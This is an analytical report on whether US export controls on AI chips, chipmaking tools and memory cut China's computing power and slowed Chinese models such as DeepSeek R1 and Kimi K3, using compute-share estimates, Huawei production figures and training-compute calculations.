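The Diffusion Rule explains very little of China's position in AI, since it barely changed chip sales to China and its main requirements never took effect. At most, it made some foreign data-centre owners more cautious for a while. The effects worth measuring come from the controls that began in October 2022 and continued alongside the rule, which cover chips, chipmaking machines and, since December 2024, the memory that AI chips need.

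The controls deprived China only if it has less computing power than it would have bought or made without them, and if the shortage changed what developers could do, for example by delaying a model. The controls were futile only if Chinese models are about as good as they would have been anyway, and arrived about as early. Neither one impressive Chinese model nor rising Chinese chip output settles the matter, because China might have done better still without the controls.

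Other things also limit Chinese computing power. Chips are scarce worldwide, and CNAS (2026) called chip production a binding constraint on new AI computing capacity. Beijing restricts imports of American chips, and *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a Chinese company getting around both governments' controls. China also spends less on AI. Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025 and $12.4 billion into Chinese AI, according to *US vs China*, a web page that draws on Stanford's AI Index. Those figures leave out state funding, which matters more in China, but a gap that large would probably have left China with fewer chips even under free trade.

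### China's share of computing power

Since 2022, about 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, according to *Geopolitics of AI* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. The estimate, published in October 2026, includes the chips that China makes itself.

Other methods give different shares. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* finds that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025, and that their share had fallen over time. That figure excludes smuggled chips. Epoch estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by then, with a median of 660,000. (An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, whatever chips supply it.) Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world total at 17.1 million. Adding the smuggled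 chips to the 5 per cent gives China about 9 per cent at the median, with a range of 7 to 14 per cent.

The range is wide because nobody can count these chips directly. Epoch AI's national shares come from customs records and estimates of domestic production. For smuggling, it relies mainly on indictments and press reports, and it counts only hardware that physically entered China, not chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Trade statistics offer a partial check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for China as lower bounds because they include only verified systems.

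Estimates of China's share of computing power also depend on the unit used. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses Epoch's ownership data to put the Chinese share at about 11 per cent, measured in gigawatts of power instead of operations. Chinese companies' chips do less computing per watt, so measuring electricity makes China's share look larger.

Some commentators think all such estimates miss a large hidden stock of computing power. *The Dark Pool*, a China AI Dispatch newsletter post, gives a Chinese total of 1,882 exaflops and asks whether chips were ever the real constraint. If that figure counts 16-bit operations, it equals about 1.9 million H100s, close to the total of about two million implied by Epoch's estimate that smuggled chips make up a third of China's computing power. The supposedly hidden computing power would then be roughly what Epoch already counts.

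### Chinese-made chips

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, is growing quickly but from a low base. Epoch AI estimates its output and Nvidia's as follows:

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips, 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| AI chips, 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Computing power, 2026, in H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |

Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia this year, or 6 per cent at the top of Epoch's range. Its newest chip, the Ascend 950, does about half as much arithmetic as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022.

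Epoch calculated the Huawei figure from the number of chips the available memory could support. Most leading AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips will use Chinese-made HBM. Another 750,000 will use slower memory, and the rest will depend on foreign HBM that Chinese companies stockpiled or smuggled. A *Wall Street Journal* report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million chips supports the total.

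The stockpile also shows that the controls work slowly. Chinese companies bought more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM before Washington restricted it in December 2024, and Epoch expects the stockpile to run out this year. Judged by Huawei's 2025 output, the restriction would have looked like a failure. If Huawei has only Chinese memory, Epoch expects its output to stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even in an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Huawei's 2030 output would reach only 12 to 18 per cent of Nvidia's 2028 output.

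These comparisons are on paper, and Huawei's chips probably do worse in practice because their software is less mature. Huawei tries to compensate by linking more chips together. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates, partly from satellite images of the cooling equipment, that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia holds 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is 7 per cent of the capacity of the largest American site, SpaceX's Colossus 2. At the H100 rate assumed earlier, Horinger could still complete 10^26 operations in about 36 days, or 71 days if the software halved its efficiency.

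### Whether a Chinese model has passed 10^26 operations

China has enough chips for a training run of 10^26 operations, but there is no good public evidence that any Chinese developer has completed one.

Outsiders estimate training compute either from a model's number of weights and training tokens, using the usual formula, or from the number of chips and how long they ran. Both methods can be applied to DeepSeek-V3, the model underlying DeepSeek's R1. The formula gives 3.3×10^24 operations. DeepSeek reported about 2.8 million chip-hours, which comes to 4.0×10^24 operations at 4×10^14 useful operations per second per chip. The estimates differ by about a fifth, which is small given that the threshold is at least 25 times higher than either.

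Moonshot AI's K2 model, released in July 2025, uses 32 billion weights per token and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to the company's technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025). That works out to about 3.0×10^24 training operations, slightly fewer than for DeepSeek-V3.

Its successor, K3, is much larger. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* reports that the model has 2.8 trillion weights and uses 104 billion of them for each token. To reach 10^26 operations, K3 would have needed about 160 trillion training tokens, ten times as many as K2 was trained on. Training on 30 trillion tokens would have taken about 1.9×10^25 operations, and training on 60 trillion about 3.7×10^25.

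The formula leaves out the computation used after the main training, when Moonshot trained K3 on tasks in 51 million small virtual machines, according to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. But even if this doubled the higher estimate, the total would be about 7.5×10^25, so K3 was probably below the threshold. Outside estimates put Grok 4, which the American company xAI released a year earlier, at about 5×10^26. Companies that keep their weights private, such as ByteDance, are harder to check, and one of them may have used more compute than Moonshot.

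### DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, a week after the Diffusion Rule came out. In February, R1 briefly matched the top American model, according to BestHub's summary of the AI Index. Many people took this as proof that the chip controls had failed.

DeepSeek's R1 couldn't have been a test of the Diffusion Rule, because DeepSeek had finished training the underlying model before the rule existed. It was also a limited test of the earlier controls, because DeepSeek trained that model on Nvidia's H800, a chip designed to comply with the 2022 limits. The H800 had slower links to other chips but did arithmetic as fast as the H100, and companies could buy it legally until Washington tightened the limits in October 2023. R1 shows how much a very good team could do with the chips that the first controls allowed.

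DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Later events support him. DeepSeek tried to train a successor to R1 on Huawei chips but couldn't complete a training run, even with help from engineers Huawei sent, and went back to Nvidia. The gap between Chinese and American models also widened again after narrowing around R1's release, according to IEEE ComSoc's *China's open source AI models to capture a larger share* (2026), which cites an Epoch estimate that Chinese models trail by about seven months on average.

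### Kimi K3

K3, released on July 16, 2026, is a better test because Moonshot built it after several more rounds of controls. Codepointer reports that it scored 57.1 on Artificial Analysis's index of model performance, just behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 59.9.

Within four days, though, Moonshot had stopped taking new subscribers. *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026) attributes this to surging demand and a shortage of computing power. An American company with a popular model might also have run short of computing power that week, but it could legally have bought or rented more of the best chips.

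K3 also does little to show that China can manage without those chips. Stan (2026) reports in *White House* that a White House official said Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips and trained on the outputs of American models, and that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed. In November, Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* recovered traces of models' starting values from their published weights, then searched for the hardware that would reproduce them. K3 and five other recent Chinese models matched Nvidia's Blackwell chips, while earlier models from the same companies matched the older Hopper generation. This shows which chips the developers used to create the starting values. They probably trained the models on the same kind of chip, but the method can't prove it.

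The best-documented deal is too small to explain how K3 was trained. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report of 32 rented servers, though Moonshot disputes the documents. With the usual eight chips per server and 10^15 useful operations per second per chip, those servers would need more than two years to reach the lower estimate of K3's training compute. If Moonshot trained K3 on Blackwell chips such as the B300, it must have had others, perhaps in foreign data centres, where Chinese companies could still rent them legally at the time.

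If so, the controls failed to stop K3 partly because they did not fully block access to American chips. The Chinese analysts of January 2025 had instead predicted that Chinese chips would replace American ones.

### How a small gap in performance fits a large gap in compute

K3's score suggests a smaller gap than most measurements do. Britain's AI Security Institute found that two recent Chinese models matched the computer-hacking skills of American models released four to seven months earlier. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, notes in the newsletter *Import AI 465* that this gap was six to ten months through most of 2025, and that it is somewhat larger on long tasks. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind across nine benchmarks. Such figures depend on how the tester draws the trend line, and scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese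 AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that a smooth line can hide a sudden jump.

Even a very large gap in compute might produce a lag of only several months, because leading developers expand so quickly. Suppose the leader puts *R* times as much effective compute into a model as its rival does, counting better methods as well as more operations, and multiplies that amount by *g* every year. The leader reached its rival's current level about log *R* / log *g* years ago. If *g* is 10, a rival with a tenth of the leader's effective compute is one year behind.

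The rival can shorten the lag by using its chips better. Moonshot AI claims that K3 gets about 2.5 times as much out of its compute as K2 did. If a Chinese developer had that advantage over an American one, *R* would fall from 10 to 4 and the lag to about seven months. American companies have improved their methods too, so the real advantage is probably smaller. Under the formula, cutting off chips has a modest effect on performance, because halving the rival's compute adds only 3.6 months to the lag.

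Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists three ways for developers with little compute to keep up: inventing better methods, copying the leaders' inventions, and training on text that the leaders' models produce. The last two are much cheaper than discovering something first, since the follower doesn't pay for the experiments that failed. A shortage of compute also gives developers a reason to economise. The Decoder's *Just like DeepSeek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* quotes an argument that Moonshot built its in-house software, Mooncake, because it had too few chips. Dylan Patel of the chip analysis firm SemiAnalysis agrees in the same article that a small, talented team made up for much of the deficit, but adds that Chinese companies could easily rent chips abroad.

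A country's total computing power is also a poor guide to how much one developer can use to train one model. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* finds that much of the world's AI computing power belongs to or serves users other than the frontier labs. If K3 was trained on 30 trillion tokens, it would have needed about 5,400 H100s for 100 days, or 0.3 per cent of the roughly two million H100-equivalents in China. China could have a tenth as many chips as America and still give one favoured laboratory all it needed for a single training run.

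Common benchmarks don't show all of the remaining gap. K3 trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on a test of writing software exploits and couldn't complete the hardest levels, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The test has only 41 tasks, so CAISI gave K3's result a large margin of error. The chip shortage probably hurts China more in ways benchmarks don't measure, because a company with few chips can try fewer ideas and serve fewer customers. Epoch estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, though lower prices and weaker demand may account for much of that difference.

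### What the controls cost China

The November 2026 limits on renting chips abroad are the clearest evidence of cause and effect so far, because companies changed their plans within days. Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. At the late-November market price of $7.19 an hour for a B300, that money would have bought about 21 million chip-hours. At 10^15 useful operations per second per chip, that is roughly 7.5×10^25 operations, two to four times the estimates for K3.

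The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to foreign computing power. Z.AI, another Chinese company, had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November, but the release may now be delayed until early 2027 or later. The sources were anonymous, and the delays have more than one cause. GLM-5.5 was already late, partly because American developers, acting independently of export controls, had become better at stopping others from training on their models' outputs.

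Even so, a company's expectation that it will take twice as long without American chips is strong evidence that the controls matter. The possible sales to China also suggest this. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. They would also more than double its present stock. Nvidia might not have had that many to sell during a worldwide shortage, and Beijing might not have let them in, so three million is closer to an upper limit than to an estimate of what China lost.

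Guo's claim of deprivation therefore holds for the quantity of computing power, though Beijing caused some of the shortage itself by discouraging purchases of the H200. It doesn't hold if it means that China can't make progress. The claim of futility is right that the controls did not keep Chinese developers from getting close to the best American models, but wrong if it means that those developers lost nothing. How much they lost is uncertain, because the lag of about seven months doesn't measure the controls' effect. Without the controls, China might still have trailed for lack of money, or it might have taken the lead.

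### Whether the controls sped up self-reliance

Chinese customers who can't buy restricted chips turn to Huawei, but restrictions on chipmaking machines limit what Huawei can sell them. Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, so it fits only about half as many transistors into a given area as Taiwan's TSMC does.

The extra customers have helped Chinese chipmakers. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said in May 2025 that export controls gave Chinese companies "the spirit" and that government support sped up their work, as SiliconANGLE (2025) reports. Huang had an interest in saying this because he wanted to sell chips to China, but later events partly support him. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* finds that Chinese chips now run popular models and are starting to train some. DeepSeek V4 worked on Huawei's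 chips from the day of its release. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a trillion-weight model on 50,000 Chinese chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines. Epoch thinks this kind of use could improve Huawei's software because demanding customers find its faults.

Most of the best Chinese developers still choose Nvidia when they can. Of 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025, only two were trained on Chinese chips, according to *GPU & AI Compute Intelligence*, a briefing from the business-data company WireScreen. If the evidence from published weights is right, DeepSeek and Moonshot responded to tighter controls by moving to newer American chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* attributes the preference for Western chips to the unstable, poorly documented software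 for Chinese ones, and expects it to last at least the next few years.

The restrictions on chipmaking machines and memory have probably outweighed this help so far, since Huawei already has more willing buyers than it can supply. The Institute for Progress (IFP) in Washington argues that selling American chips to China would do little to change this, because Beijing would reserve some of its market for Chinese suppliers anyway. Beijing's resistance to the H200 in early 2026 fits that prediction. It also suggests that the government would have pursued self-reliance even without American chip controls, though perhaps more slowly, and while DeepSeek and Moonshot still bought openly from Nvidia.
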